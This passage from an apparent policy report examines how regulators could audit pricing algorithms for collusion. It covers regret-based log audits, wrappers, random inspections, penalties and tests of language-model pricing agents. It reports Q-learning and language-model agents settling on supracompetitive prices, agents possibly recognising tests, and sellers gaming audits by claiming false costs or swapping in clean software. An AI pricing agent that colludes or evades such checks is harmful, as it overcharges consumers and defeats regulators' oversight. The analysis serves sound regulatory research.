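If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, the pattern of prices approaches a correlated equilibrium. Sellers' prices may then move together, for instance because all of them see the same holiday coming, but no seller could gain in a single round by departing from its price. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, adds that a seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, which matters if the standard is to be a legal duty. Algorithms that meet it have existed for about twenty years.

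### Two sellers with different costs

The main example in this research is a market with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. One buyer arrives in each round. The buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer chooses the product with the larger gap between valuation and price, or nothing if both prices are too high. When seller 1 is the cheaper of the two, the probability that it makes the sale is

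$$x_1=\frac{1-p_2^2}{2}+p_2-p_1$$

The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Hartline and colleagues give 0.60 and 0.66 as an example of collusive prices. The demand formula gives these profits per round.

| Situation | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Collusion | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.171 | 0.120 |
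| Seller 1 switches to its best price | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.177 | 0.108 |
| Seller 2 switches to its best price | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.152 | 0.130 |

When its rival charges 0.66, seller 1 sells with probability 0.942 − $p_1$. It earns 0.1711 at a price of 0.60 and 0.1773 at its best price, 0.521, so its regret from colluding is about 0.006. Seller 2's regret is about 0.009. Both are small because profit changes little near its maximum. Seller 1 charges about a fifth more than under competition, but its regret is less than 4% of its profit, so an auditor has to measure regret precisely.

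The regulator also has to know the seller's cost. When seller 1 charges 0.60 and its rival charges 0.66, seller 1's regret is $(c-0.258)^2/4$, where *c* is the cost the regulator assumes.

| Assumed cost | Best price against 0.66 | Regret from charging 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true cost) | 0.52 | 0.0062 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.0029 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.0008 |
| 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.0000 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.0004 |

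A seller whose cost really was 0.26 would be right to charge 0.60. If the regulator cannot rule out that cost, it cannot tell a colluding seller's log from that of an honest seller with higher costs.

### Regret against a single best price

A simpler measure, called external or best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with the most it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Many standard learning algorithms keep this kind of regret low. Hartline and colleagues reject this measure as a legal test because a colluding seller with private information can pass it.

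In their example, seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The low price earns it 0.020 per round on average and the high price 0.158, for a total of 0.178. The best fixed price, 0.521, would have earned 0.177. Seller 1 therefore has no regret against any single price, even though it does not compete for the buyers who are willing to pay more.

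Calibrated regret reveals this because it is computed separately for each price. The price of 0.30 is the best one for buyers with low valuations. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have raised seller 1's profit by 0.013 per round, and replacing it with 0.521 would have raised profit by 0.019. Claiming a false cost also helps this seller less. To justify 0.66, its cost would have to be about 0.38, but then it would lose money whenever it charged 0.30. Whatever single cost the regulator assumes, the seller's calibrated regret is at least 0.006.

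Hartline and colleagues (2025) show that the weaker test can fail even when neither seller has private information. They study mean-based algorithms, which nearly always charge a price with one of the best records so far. In a market they constructed, an opponent can steer any such algorithm so that both sellers charge supracompetitive prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has any regret against a single best price. The proof does not show how common this is. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) similarly proves that algorithms with no calibrated regret are domination-avoiding, provided that differences in reward are not too small, while algorithms with no regret against a single best price may not be.

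The stricter test also covers high prices that arise without threats. Mallesh Pai, an economist at Rice University, told Quanta Magazine (*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025) that without a threat or agreement, regulators can hardly object to prices just because they feel wrong. Calibrated regret gives regulators a more definite basis for objecting. In the example by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller learned to charge just under 1 while the other drew its prices at random and earned 0.37 per round. The second seller would fail an audit by a wide margin because it could have earned nearly 1 per round by always slightly undercutting the first.

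### From the log to a verdict

The audit needs more than a list of prices. A log of what happened at 0.60 contains no record of what would have happened at 0.50, so the seller has to vary its prices at random and record the probability of each. Hartline and colleagues suggest that cryptography could assure the regulator that the seller really drew its prices with those probabilities. The audit then has four steps:

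1. The seller hands over, for every round, the price it charged, the amount it sold, and the probability it gave to each possible price.
2. The regulator estimates sales at the prices the seller did not charge. It divides the sales in each round by the probability of the price charged in that round, and counts zero for every other price. A price that the seller rarely tried therefore gets a large weight each time it appears.
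3. The regulator calculates the seller's regret for every cost in a range it considers plausible, and keeps the lowest figure. The seller gets the benefit of the doubt about its costs.
4. The regulator adds a margin of error and compares the total with a limit, which is twice a chosen target regret *r*. The seller passes if the total is no higher.

Suppose seller 1 charges 0.60 with probability 0.9 and 0.50 with probability 0.1, while its rival stays at 0.66. In 1,000 rounds, seller 1 will charge 0.50 about 100 times and make about 44 sales at that price. Because it charges 0.50 with probability one tenth, each of those sales counts as ten, and the regulator estimates that charging 0.50 throughout would have produced about 440 sales. At the true cost of 0.1, that is a profit of 0.177 per round, compared with 0.171 at 0.60. Switching to 0.50 would have gained 0.006 in each round priced at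 0.60, and these are nine tenths of all rounds, so the estimated regret is about 0.005 per round.

The margin of error in the fourth step puts the burden of proof on the seller. The margin grows when the seller chooses some prices with very low probability, because the estimates for those prices are then unreliable. As a result, a seller that hardly ever experiments will fail the audit whether or not it colludes.

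### How much data the audit needs

In the example above, 1,000 rounds are far too few, because the typical chance error in the estimated gain is about 0.03, roughly five times the gain. The seller would need a log of almost 400,000 rounds to reduce the error to a quarter of the gain.

Hartline and colleagues prove a general guarantee that holds for any pattern of demand. Let *k* be the number of permitted prices, $\bar p$ the highest of them, $\underline{\pi}$ the lowest probability that the seller gives to any price, and α the accepted risk of error. The required number of rounds is

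$$T=2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\Big)^2$$

With that much data, a seller whose true regret is at most *r* passes, and one whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost fails, each with probability at least 1 − α. A seller between the two may pass or fail. The next table shows the formula's results for a highest price of 1 and a 5% risk of error. A target of 0.003 suits the two-seller market because seller 1's regret from colluding there was about 0.006, twice the target.

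| Permitted prices | Lowest probability of any price | Target regret | Rounds required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 million |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 546 million |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 6.8 billion |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1.9 trillion |

A shop that drew a separate price for each of 1,000 visitors a day would need about 1,500 years to collect 546 million rounds. The formula is conservative because it covers the worst case. The direct calculation for seller 1 reduces the time to about 13 months, but a shop with 20 visitors a day would still need more than 50 years. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider the audit more suitable for online markets with very frequent transactions. They leave finding a better bound as an open question.

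Experiments also cost the seller money. The 2024 paper describes an add-on for algorithms that experiment too little. With probability $k\underline{\pi}$, the add-on replaces the algorithm's price with a permitted price picked at random. If the highest price is 1, this raises the seller's regret by at most $k\underline{\pi}$. With ten prices and a lowest probability of 0.01, the seller would price at random in a tenth of all rounds, and the bound on the extra regret would be 0.1, far above either target in the table.

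A seller could experiment less, but then it would need a longer log. If it caps its extra regret at the target *r*, the required number of rounds grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/*r*, so halving the target multiplies the data by about 16. A regulator that wants to catch mild collusion therefore has to demand very long logs, costly experiments or both.

### Prices the seller never charged

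The 2024 audit requires a seller to give every permitted price some chance of being chosen in every round. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues called this too restrictive. Some sellers prefer 2.99 to 3.00 or avoid the number 13, and others know enough about their market to rule out certain prices. Many sellers also keep no record of the probability of choosing each price.

The refined audit measures pessimistic regret, the highest regret that is consistent with the log. The regulator assumes that a higher price never increases sales. If the seller could not have charged 3.00 in some round but could have charged 2.99, the regulator assumes that 3.00 would have sold as much as 2.99. If the seller could not have charged any lower price either, the regulator assumes that every buyer would have bought at 3.00.

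For a seller that charges 2.99 and skips 3.00, the assumption adds at most a cent per unit to its regret. It adds much more for a seller that never varies its price. If seller 1 always charges its competitive price of 0.50 and the permitted prices are 0.05 apart, the regulator would have to assume that every buyer would have bought at 0.45. This gives a pessimistic regret of about 0.19, which is more than the seller's profit. The refinement reduces the number of prices a seller has to try, but a seller with one fixed price still can't prove that the price is competitive.

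Hartline and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot safely assume a seller's regret is lower than the pessimistic figure. An auditor cannot rule out that figure from the log, so a more lenient test could pass a seller with lasting calibrated regret. They also show how a regulator could estimate price probabilities that were not recorded. If an algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, the share of nearby rounds in which it charged a price is a good estimate of that price's probability. Nobody has yet designed a test to confirm from the log that an algorithm changes slowly enough.

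### Q-learning programs and the wrong cost

The same paper tries the audit on Q-learning programs in the two-seller market. Each program could choose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95, and charged a random one in 1% of rounds. The programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not have learned to punish a price cut. The researchers ran the market 100 times for a million rounds each. In most runs, the sellers ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Their profits rose from 0.159 and 0.114 to 0.169 and 0.122.

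Using seller 1's true cost of 0.1, the audit estimated the seller's regret at about 0.012. The seller would fail under the researchers' example limit of 0.006. A ban on reward-punishment schemes would have missed these programs, because their high prices came from errors in learning.

A regulator who is unsure of the cost could reach a different verdict. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimated regret drops to about 0.003, and the seller passes. Better estimates of demand would not solve this problem, because the researchers found the same pattern when they calculated regret from the true demand, with the lowest regret at a cost of about 0.25.

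Hartline and colleagues' programs received the correct cost and still settled on prices that would suit a seller with higher costs. The researchers distinguish this from a seller entering a false cost to obtain higher prices. An honest manager could therefore own a program that charges too much and passes the audit.

They propose supplementing the audit, which works like a per se rule, with a rule-of-reason inquiry into costs. The regulator would study the industry and the firm to narrow the range of plausible costs. Seller 1 would no longer pass if the regulator could show that its cost was between 0.08 and 0.12. They add that a regulator could require third-party pricing software to record the costs that customers enter.

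An inquiry into a seller's costs would be easier in some industries than in others. A petrol station has invoices showing what it paid for fuel. A hotel's cost of selling a room today includes losing the chance to sell it tomorrow to someone who would pay more, and experts could disagree about how large that cost is. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout the log. Wholesale fuel prices change constantly, so the regulator would have to use short logs, which contain less data, or extend the method to changing costs.

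### A wrapper that enforces low regret

In 2023, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner proposed acting before high prices last long enough to appear in a log. A firm could use any pricing algorithm but would have to run it inside a second program, which they call a pricing wrapper. Hartline and colleagues classify this requirement as another possible per se rule, because it would prohibit any algorithm without a wrapper.

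The algorithm recommends a price in each round, and the wrapper either uses it or sets a different one. From its record of costs, recommendations, prices and profits, the wrapper estimates the firm's regrets, which are how much more the firm would have earned, for each cost and each price charged, by charging another price or following the recommendation. It then shifts towards the choices that would have earned more. Known methods bring all of these regrets close to zero over time, even though the wrapper observes sales only at the prices it charges.

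If the algorithm keeps recommending 0.60 to seller 1 while the rival charges 0.66, the wrapper will occasionally try other prices, learn that 0.52 earns more, and start charging about 0.52. When the algorithm's recommendations earn more than any fixed price for each cost, the wrapper will follow them most of the time, so a good competitive algorithm should lose little profit from being wrapped.

The wrapper runs inside the firm and can use the firm's actual costs, so the regulator does not have to infer them from prices. But the regulator would have to check that the firm enters its costs truthfully and does not bypass the wrapper. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner leave open how long that would be in a realistic market.

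Both the wrapper and the audit count only profit from the current round. A competitive firm that looks ahead, for instance by charging more while it has a long backlog of orders, therefore has regret by this measure. A regulator could let firms include the value of future business, but if the definition were loose enough to include the benefit of avoiding a price war, the test would excuse collusion.

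### Competitors that buy from the same supplier

An auditor can calculate calibrated regret from one firm's log without knowing whether the firm had an agreement with anyone. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington (2024) proposes a test for cases where several competitors use pricing software from the same supplier and a court has to decide whether they agreed to adopt it together.

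Evidence that a firm acted against its own interest often helps to prove an agreement, but it is hard to find here because software that responds better to changes in demand can be worth buying even if no competitor buys it. Harrington therefore looks for differences in how the supplier would design the software. If competitors agreed to adopt it, the supplier acts like a cartel manager, and adopters' prices rise with the share of firms that adopt. If each firm decided independently, adopters' average price does not depend on that share and equals the average price of non-adopters.

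The second prediction is surprising, because one might expect a supplier to make its product more valuable by reducing competition among its customers. One explanation is that a firm will pay only for the extra profit it makes by adopting the software. When adopters keep prices high, firms without the software also benefit, so higher prices do little to increase what a firm will pay for it.

In Harrington's model, a firm sells $a-bp+dP$, where *p* is its own price, *P* is the average price of its rivals, and *a* is a level of demand that varies around a mean μ. Without an agreement, the average price is $(\mu+bc)/(2b-d)$, where *c* is the cost. The table below uses the illustrative values μ = 10, *b* = 2, *d* = 1 and *c* = 1. It assumes that adopters with an agreement maximise their joint profit, while every other firm maximises its own.

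| Share of firms that adopt | Average price without an agreement | Adopters' average price with an agreement | Non-adopters' average price with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.00 | 4.22 | 4.02 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 4.92 | 4.18 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 5.50 | – |

Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* suggests that the test could help a competition authority choose markets to investigate, and could support other evidence of a violation of Article 101 of the EU treaty. According to the summary, the study of German petrol stations in effect carried out the test and found higher prices where more stations adopted pricing algorithms. But the test is informative only once investigators know that the firms share a supplier, and the stations in that study may not have shared one.

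Evidence from the US rental market is mixed. Harrington reports that Calder-Wang and Kim found in 2023 that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in downturns than other buildings did, which suggests better pricing. They also found that rents were higher for adopters and non-adopters alike where more buildings used the software, which suggests weaker competition.

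In a later article, *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington warns that a supplier may have reason to recommend supracompetitive prices without its customers' support or knowledge. A court that found prices rising with adoption would then still need evidence that the customers were involved before it could infer an agreement. A defendant in litigation over hotel software retained Harrington after he began the 2024 study, though he states that nobody funded the study.

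### Honest sellers who fail and colluding sellers who pass

A seller can fail the data audit just by pricing badly. Hartline notes that the audit cannot distinguish a seller who deliberately leads the market to high prices from an ignorant seller who charges a high price without knowing whether it is a good one. Neither is responding competitively, but only the first is doing anything that resembles collusion.

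Hartline and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem. They argue that firms buy pricing algorithms to increase their profits, that good algorithms are widely available, and that a firm has no sound business reason to use a bad one. This argument is more convincing for a large online retailer than for a small shop that adds 30% to its costs. Under a per se rule, the shop would break the law through a crude habit that may not harm its customers.

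Regret also counts against sellers that charge too little. When its rival charges 0.66, seller 1 has the same regret at 0.44 as at 0.60, although 0.44 is below its competitive price. A regulator that knew the seller's cost precisely would fail the seller at either price. The regulator could avoid failing it at 0.44 by counting only the gains from price cuts, but the published audit also counts gains from price increases.

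Sellers can also pass the audit while charging more than they should. Besides acting as if their costs were higher, they can ignore information that would have led them to lower prices. If a hotel knows which nights will be quiet but charges the same price every night, its log contains no sign of that knowledge. Hartline and colleagues accept these gaps because, in their view, courts cannot know what sellers are thinking in ordinary cases either.

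Passing the audit also clears a seller only for the period the log covers. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller whose software flips a coin at the start to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the regulator knows about the coin. They defend this as judging conduct by its results. They also prove that no test of a single log can reliably estimate an algorithm's regret across all the ways it might have behaved.

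An audit covers only one period, which matters for what a firm should gain by passing. In July 2026, Hartline and colleagues suggested safe harbours, which would protect firms from liability if their algorithms pass a statistical test on data from actual use. This protection would match what the test measures if it covered only the audited period. Extending it to the algorithm itself would go further, because the same program could settle on higher prices the following year. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of profitable coordination that tests of price levels cannot distinguish from honest conduct. Under certain conditions, regret audits also fail to distinguish the two.

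## Random audits: who is inspected, how often and with what penalty

An algorithm that passes a test or a data audit can still push prices up later, sometimes quickly. Fish and colleagues' agents reached supracompetitive prices within 300 rounds, which is about ten months for a shop that reprices daily and under two weeks for one that reprices hourly. A yearly inspection on a known date would leave most of that time unchecked, and a dishonest firm could install a harmless version the day before.

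In a random audit, the authority chooses at random which firms to inspect or when to inspect them. No competition authority appears to select pricing algorithms this way, and nobody seems to have published a full proposal for it. The closest proposals do not include random selection. Calvano and colleagues argue in *Science* that authorities can audit and test algorithms, but they do not discuss which ones to pick. Hartline and colleagues would have every seller submit its log. *Algorithmic Collusion and Scrutiny* (2020), an Australian law journal article, proposes letting the country's competition regulator audit and test algorithms proactively.

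### What a lottery adds

Suppose each algorithm faces a 10% chance of inspection per year. If the authority held one draw every January, the 90% of firms not drawn would know they were safe for a year. A monthly draw with a chance of about 0.9% creates the same yearly risk but shortens the safe period to a month. For the same reason, firms that have just been inspected need to stay in the pool.

The authority can also choose at random which date to examine. If firms have to keep dated copies of their software, an inspector can ask in November for the version that ran on 14 March. A firm would then gain nothing by switching to a clean version when the inspector's letter arrives. However, random selection only hides the date from the firm, and a language-model agent may still recognise that it is being tested.

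A random sample also allows the authority to estimate how common collusion is. If it investigates 50 firms with odd prices and finds that 40 are colluding, it has learned very little about the thousands of firms it left alone. With a random sample it can generalise, after correcting for the test's own mistakes. Let *s* be the share of collusive algorithms that the test catches, *e* the share of competitive ones that it wrongly flags, and *f* the share of the sample that fails. The estimated share of collusive algorithms is

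$$\hat{p}=\frac{f-e}{s-e}$$

With *s* = 0.90 and *e* = 0.05, a failure rate of 9.25% means that 5% of algorithms collude, so the raw failure rate is almost twice the true rate of collusion. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 4.7 percentage points either way for a sample of 200 and 2.1 for a sample of 1,000. More seriously, nobody has measured *s* and *e* for pricing algorithms in real use. If the test flagged 9% of competitive algorithms, the same 9.25% failure rate would mean that hardly any algorithms collude.

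### Audits that start from suspicion

Authorities currently begin investigations with a suspicion. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is "actively screening for algorithmic collusion" with machine learning and AI agents as well as older methods, and it pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels, according to its *AI and collusion* (2026). In February 2026 it opened a case on whether competing hotel chains shared sensitive information through the data company CoStar (CMA, *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services*, 2026). The European Commission is conducting several investigations of algorithmic pricing, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* (2026).

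An authority catches more colluders per audit when it targets suspicious markets than when it picks algorithms at random. Suppose 100 of 2,000 algorithms collude, the authority can audit 200, and each audit of a colluder has a 90% chance of catching it. If the authority picks at random, it will inspect about 10 colluders and catch 9. If screening leads it to markets where one algorithm in five colludes, it will inspect about 40 and catch 36.

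Firms can learn what triggers an audit and avoid it. *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms* (An, Xu and Zhu, 2025) models two firms that choose how much to produce, and so collude by producing less. When both firms' costs are fixed and known, the authority audits only if output falls below a fraction θ of the competitive level. The firms can collude by producing exactly that fraction, which earns each of them θ(3 − 2θ) times its competitive profit. If θ is 0.9, each gains 8% without risking an audit, almost two thirds of the 12.5% it would gain if the two acted as a monopoly.

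When firms' costs are private and vary, low output may come from collusion or from high costs that month. If catching colluders is worth enough relative to the cost of an audit, the authority does best to audit with some probability. This is probably the closest existing theory comes to a random audit, although the probability still depends on how much the firms produce.

An and colleagues also simulated the game with Q-learning programs playing both firms and the authority. Without an authority, the firms produced 18% less than the competitive quantity when their costs were fixed and 5% less when their costs varied. The authority brought output back to the competitive level or higher, but when firms' costs varied, it succeeded only if a detection was worth at least about twice the cost of an audit. As the firms produced more, the authority learned to audit less. A real agency judged on successful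 cases has a similar reason to stop looking when firms behave well. A lottery with a rate fixed by law would avoid this problem, which is a case for choosing some audits by lottery and the rest based on suspicion.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let *G* be the extra profit a firm makes from a year of collusion, *a* the yearly chance of an audit, *d* the chance that the audit detects the collusion, and *F* the penalty. Collusion does not pay if

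$$a\,d\,F>G$$

If a firm has a 10% chance of being audited each year and an audit detects collusion 90% of the time, the penalty has to exceed *G*/0.09, or about 11.1 times the yearly gain. A firm with a 9% yearly chance of being caught will collude for 11.1 years on average before that happens, so the required penalty is about the same as the total profit it can expect to collect from colluding. An authority that could recover all of that profit, with interest and a little extra, would remove the incentive to collude.

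A penalty covering the whole period of collusion would require records going back to its start. If firms kept records for only three years, and the penalty covered only those years, the penalty would have to be about 3.7 times the gain over that period.

Existing penalties may be far too small to deter collusion. In the logit market described earlier, two firms that move from the competitive to the monopoly price each gain profit worth about 16% of their turnover. Under the same audit and detection rates, the penalty would have to exceed 180% of yearly turnover. UK law caps fines at 10% of turnover, so the expected fine is at most 0.9% of turnover a year. In that market, even a price increase from 1.47 to 1.50 adds more profit than that. The cap matters less for a large company that colludes on a few products, because it applies to the turnover of the whole business. Individuals can also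 be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime. But all of these penalties require a breach of competition law, and firms whose programs each learned to collude independently may not have broken it.

A bill before the US Congress, the *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, would set a much larger penalty. One of its two measures is the total price of everything the firm sold using the unlawful algorithm. At the monopoly price in the logit market, that is about six times the gain from colluding, however long the violation lasts. The other measure is at least $10,000 a day. Both would apply only to algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, so a program that learned to retaliate using public prices would not be covered.

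Garra cites a 2005 model by Harrington in which damages that increase with the overcharge lower the price that a cartel eventually settles on. In the model, a fixed fine has no effect on that price, because the fine is the same whether the cartel overcharges a little or a lot.

The formula assumes that firms calculate precisely, but evidence on random inspection in other fields suggests that people respond to it more unevenly. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, a real but partial improvement. In a Danish experiment described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues 2011), tax officials audited a random group of taxpayers and later sent letters threatening audits to another random group. Both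 measures increased self-reported income. Neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported, where there was almost no evasion to begin with. For pricing algorithms, this suggests that reliable records held by someone other than the firm could be as effective as frequent inspections.

### Innocent firms among those that fail

A random audit inspects mostly innocent firms, so even a fairly accurate test is an unreliable basis for punishment. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of 2,000 algorithms collude, but that a more accurate test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 5% of the others. It will correctly flag 90 algorithms and wrongly flag 95, so about half of the firms that fail are innocent. That share depends heavily on how common collusion is among the algorithms inspected.

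| Share of inspected algorithms that collude | Correctly flagged per 1,000 | Wrongly flagged per 1,000 | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |

An authority should therefore treat a failed random audit as a reason to look closer. If it gave all 185 flagged firms a second, independent test with the same error rates, 81 colluders and about 5 innocent firms would fail again. The share of flagged firms that are innocent would drop from 51% to under 6%.

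Testing firms twice works only if the second test is independent of the first. A seller with unusually high costs may fail a data audit because the regulator assumed lower ones, and it would fail again if the regulator repeated the audit with the same assumption. If half of the wrongly flagged firms failed the second test for this reason, 37% of the firms that failed twice would still be innocent. A better second stage would use a different kind of evidence, such as forced price cuts on a preserved copy of the algorithm and an inquiry into the seller's costs.

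Errors also weaken deterrence. Harrington points out that managers have less reason to obey when a conviction depends less on what their firm actually did. In the formula, what matters is how much colluding adds to the risk of a penalty, so the condition becomes

$$a\,(d-e)\,F>G$$

With one test, the minimum penalty rises from 11.1 to 11.8 times the yearly gain. With two independent tests, it rises to 12.4 times because the second test misses some colluders. This increase is small compared with the benefit of sparing 90 of the 95 innocent firms.

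Even when a manager neither intended nor noticed any collusion, making the firm repay its extra profit would remove the reward for leaving the software alone. The authority could reserve penalties of several times that profit for firms that ignored warnings, destroyed records or failed another audit after promising a correction.

### Whether software responds to a penalty

A pricing algorithm responds only to the data it receives, and a fine usually goes to the company's lawyers. Even if the owner entered the fine into the software, a Q-learning program would hardly learn from it. If the program reprices hourly, a penalty that comes once in 11 years comes once in about 97,000 rounds. It would lower the program's estimated value only for the price and situation in effect when the bill arrived, which may have nothing to do with the collusion. Learning was much easier in An and colleagues' simulations,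 because the programs' input included whether an audit had taken place in the previous round, and the authority audited about half the time early in training.

The penalty therefore has to work through the manager, who can replace the software, change its goal or test it. If the software is a language-model agent, the manager can also tell it about the regulator.

Garra tested three interventions on agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. Each combination had seven runs of 300 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds. The index here is the price version.

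| Intervention | Average price, profit prompt | Index, profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt | Index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The warning about a regulator and possible penalties cost nothing and closed more than half of the gap to the competitive price, but the agent's owner could also delete it at no cost. Under the undercutting prompt, prices rose slightly with the warning, from 1.398 to 1.453, so it may have led some agents pricing below the competitive level to raise their prices. With seven runs, the difference could easily be chance.

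The second intervention reduced the profit that the agents saw, without giving them any information about a regulator. In every round, the simulator calculated each firm's overcharge by multiplying its sales by the amount its price exceeded the competitive price. It added 15% of this to a running total that otherwise shrank by a tenth per round. It then multiplied the total by a chance of detection and deducted the result from the profit the agents saw. The chance of detection started at 2% and rose when average prices over the previous 25 rounds were well above the competitive level.

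If both firms in Garra's market of 100 potential buyers held the monopoly price, each would earn 33.7 per round before the penalty. The chance of detection would reach 66% and the deduction would be about 16.3, leaving each firm 17.4, which is less than the competitive profit of 22.3. At a price of 1.65, however, the deduction is only about 2, and each firm keeps 26.9. Moderate collusion would still have been more profitable than competition, yet the agents' final prices averaged 1.51. The deterrence condition therefore cannot explain the whole drop in prices. Perhaps the agents stopped trying higher prices after very high ones reduced their profits, or perhaps other runs would have ended at higher prices.

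The simulator in this experiment knew the competitive price and made a small, certain deduction in every round. This works more like a tax on high prices than like a fine that comes rarely or never, so the experiment did not test a random audit. Garra chose this design to reduce the variation between runs. It does suggest how a firm could make its pricing software account for the risk of a fine, by subtracting the expected penalty from the profit reported to the software. A regulator would then have to check that the firm did so.

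The third intervention also has little to do with auditing, despite the word "random". Garra added a third seller that set a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 in each round, regardless of what the others charged. With the extra competitor, the competitive price for the other two firms fell from 1.47 to 1.39 and their monopoly price from 1.92 to 1.56. The agents priced below even the new competitive price. An authority cannot normally become a seller in every market it worries about, and the design does not separate the effect of unpredictable prices from that of having another competitor. A third seller with a constant price would have been a useful comparison.

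Seven runs per condition are too few to rank these interventions. All seven runs without an intervention ended above the competitive price, compared with three of seven when the simulator deducted damages. If the deduction had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time. Three out of seven is also compatible with a true rate between 10% and 82%. All the runs used one model, and earlier experiments found that the same prompts gave quite different prices on GPT-4. Garra calls the effects exploratory and notes that the penalty's settings are not theoretically optimal.

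### What an auditor needs and who can demand it

To replay an algorithm's decisions, an inspector needs everything a firm would submit for a simulated test, including any prompts and saved notes, in the version that was running at the time. The data audit also requires the algorithm's log of prices, sales and probabilities. With hourly prices, the log for one product has fewer than 9,000 rows a year, so it is cheap to store.

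Preserving the model can be harder. A firm that rents a language model over the internet has no copy of it, and the supplier may withdraw or replace it before the audit. A rule about records would therefore have to cover suppliers as well as sellers. It would also have to prevent firms from editing old versions. Firms could send the authority a cryptographic fingerprint of each version when they start using it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the software, but it would no longer match if the firm later changed a single character.

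In the United States, the Justice Department can issue civil investigative demands and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue subpoenas, but generally only as part of an investigation. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act suits random audits better because it lets the commission order companies to file reports for a study without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In July 2024, the FTC used it to question eight companies about products that set prices using consumers' data. An order to ten or more companies generally needs clearance from the White House budget office, which would delay an audit of a large sample.

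The pending bill would create a more direct route by letting the Justice Department or the FTC demand a report from a firm without suspecting it of wrongdoing. Either agency could therefore choose the recipients by lot. Within 30 days of a written request, a firm would have to report who developed its pricing algorithm, what rules and data it uses, whether a person reviews its prices, and what has changed since the request arrived. A senior officer would certify the report under penalty of perjury.

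But the report would only be a description, because the clause does not require the firm to hand over code, logs or old versions, or to let anyone run the software. An inspector would learn almost nothing about how a Q-learning program treats rivals from an honest description of it. DLA Piper's *The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act* (2025) argues that the bill is also poorly drafted and conflicts with existing antitrust law. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

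In the UK, the CMA needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a case under the Competition Act. It can also investigate a whole market, which it says would let it address coordination by algorithms without proving a common understanding. Skadden's *Pricing Algorithms* (2022) notes that the CMA had earlier listed audits of algorithms among the remedies it might impose. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the CMA stronger powers over the largest digital firms, including powers to require information, gain access and obtain reports from skilled persons, and requires firms to preserve information. The Act also lets the CMA demand information from sellers of motor fuel and fine those that fail to answer without a reasonable excuse. That power has been fully in force since January 2025 and covers the kind of market in which the German study found higher margins.

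Software suppliers are often abroad. Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* explains that the CMA can now demand documents held outside the UK, including from foreign companies that are under investigation or have a UK connection. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that UK regulators are assessing how far their existing powers apply to AI agents.

The European Commission can request information and inspect premises when it investigates a suspected infringement. Under Regulation 1/2003, it can also open an inquiry into a whole sector if rigid prices or other circumstances suggest that competition may be restricted. Such an inquiry could include a random sample of sellers. Neither power appears to require ordinary sellers to keep dated copies of their pricing software before an investigation begins.

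Trade secrets are a bigger concern in random audits than in ordinary cases, because most firms that have to open their software have done nothing wrong. The US bill would treat every report as a confidential trade secret and exempt it from public records requests. The two agencies could share reports with each other and with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal technical agency, which could not pass them on. To protect code and model settings further, an authority could run its tests on the firm's own computers and take away only the results.

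### Periodic self-tests and small sellers

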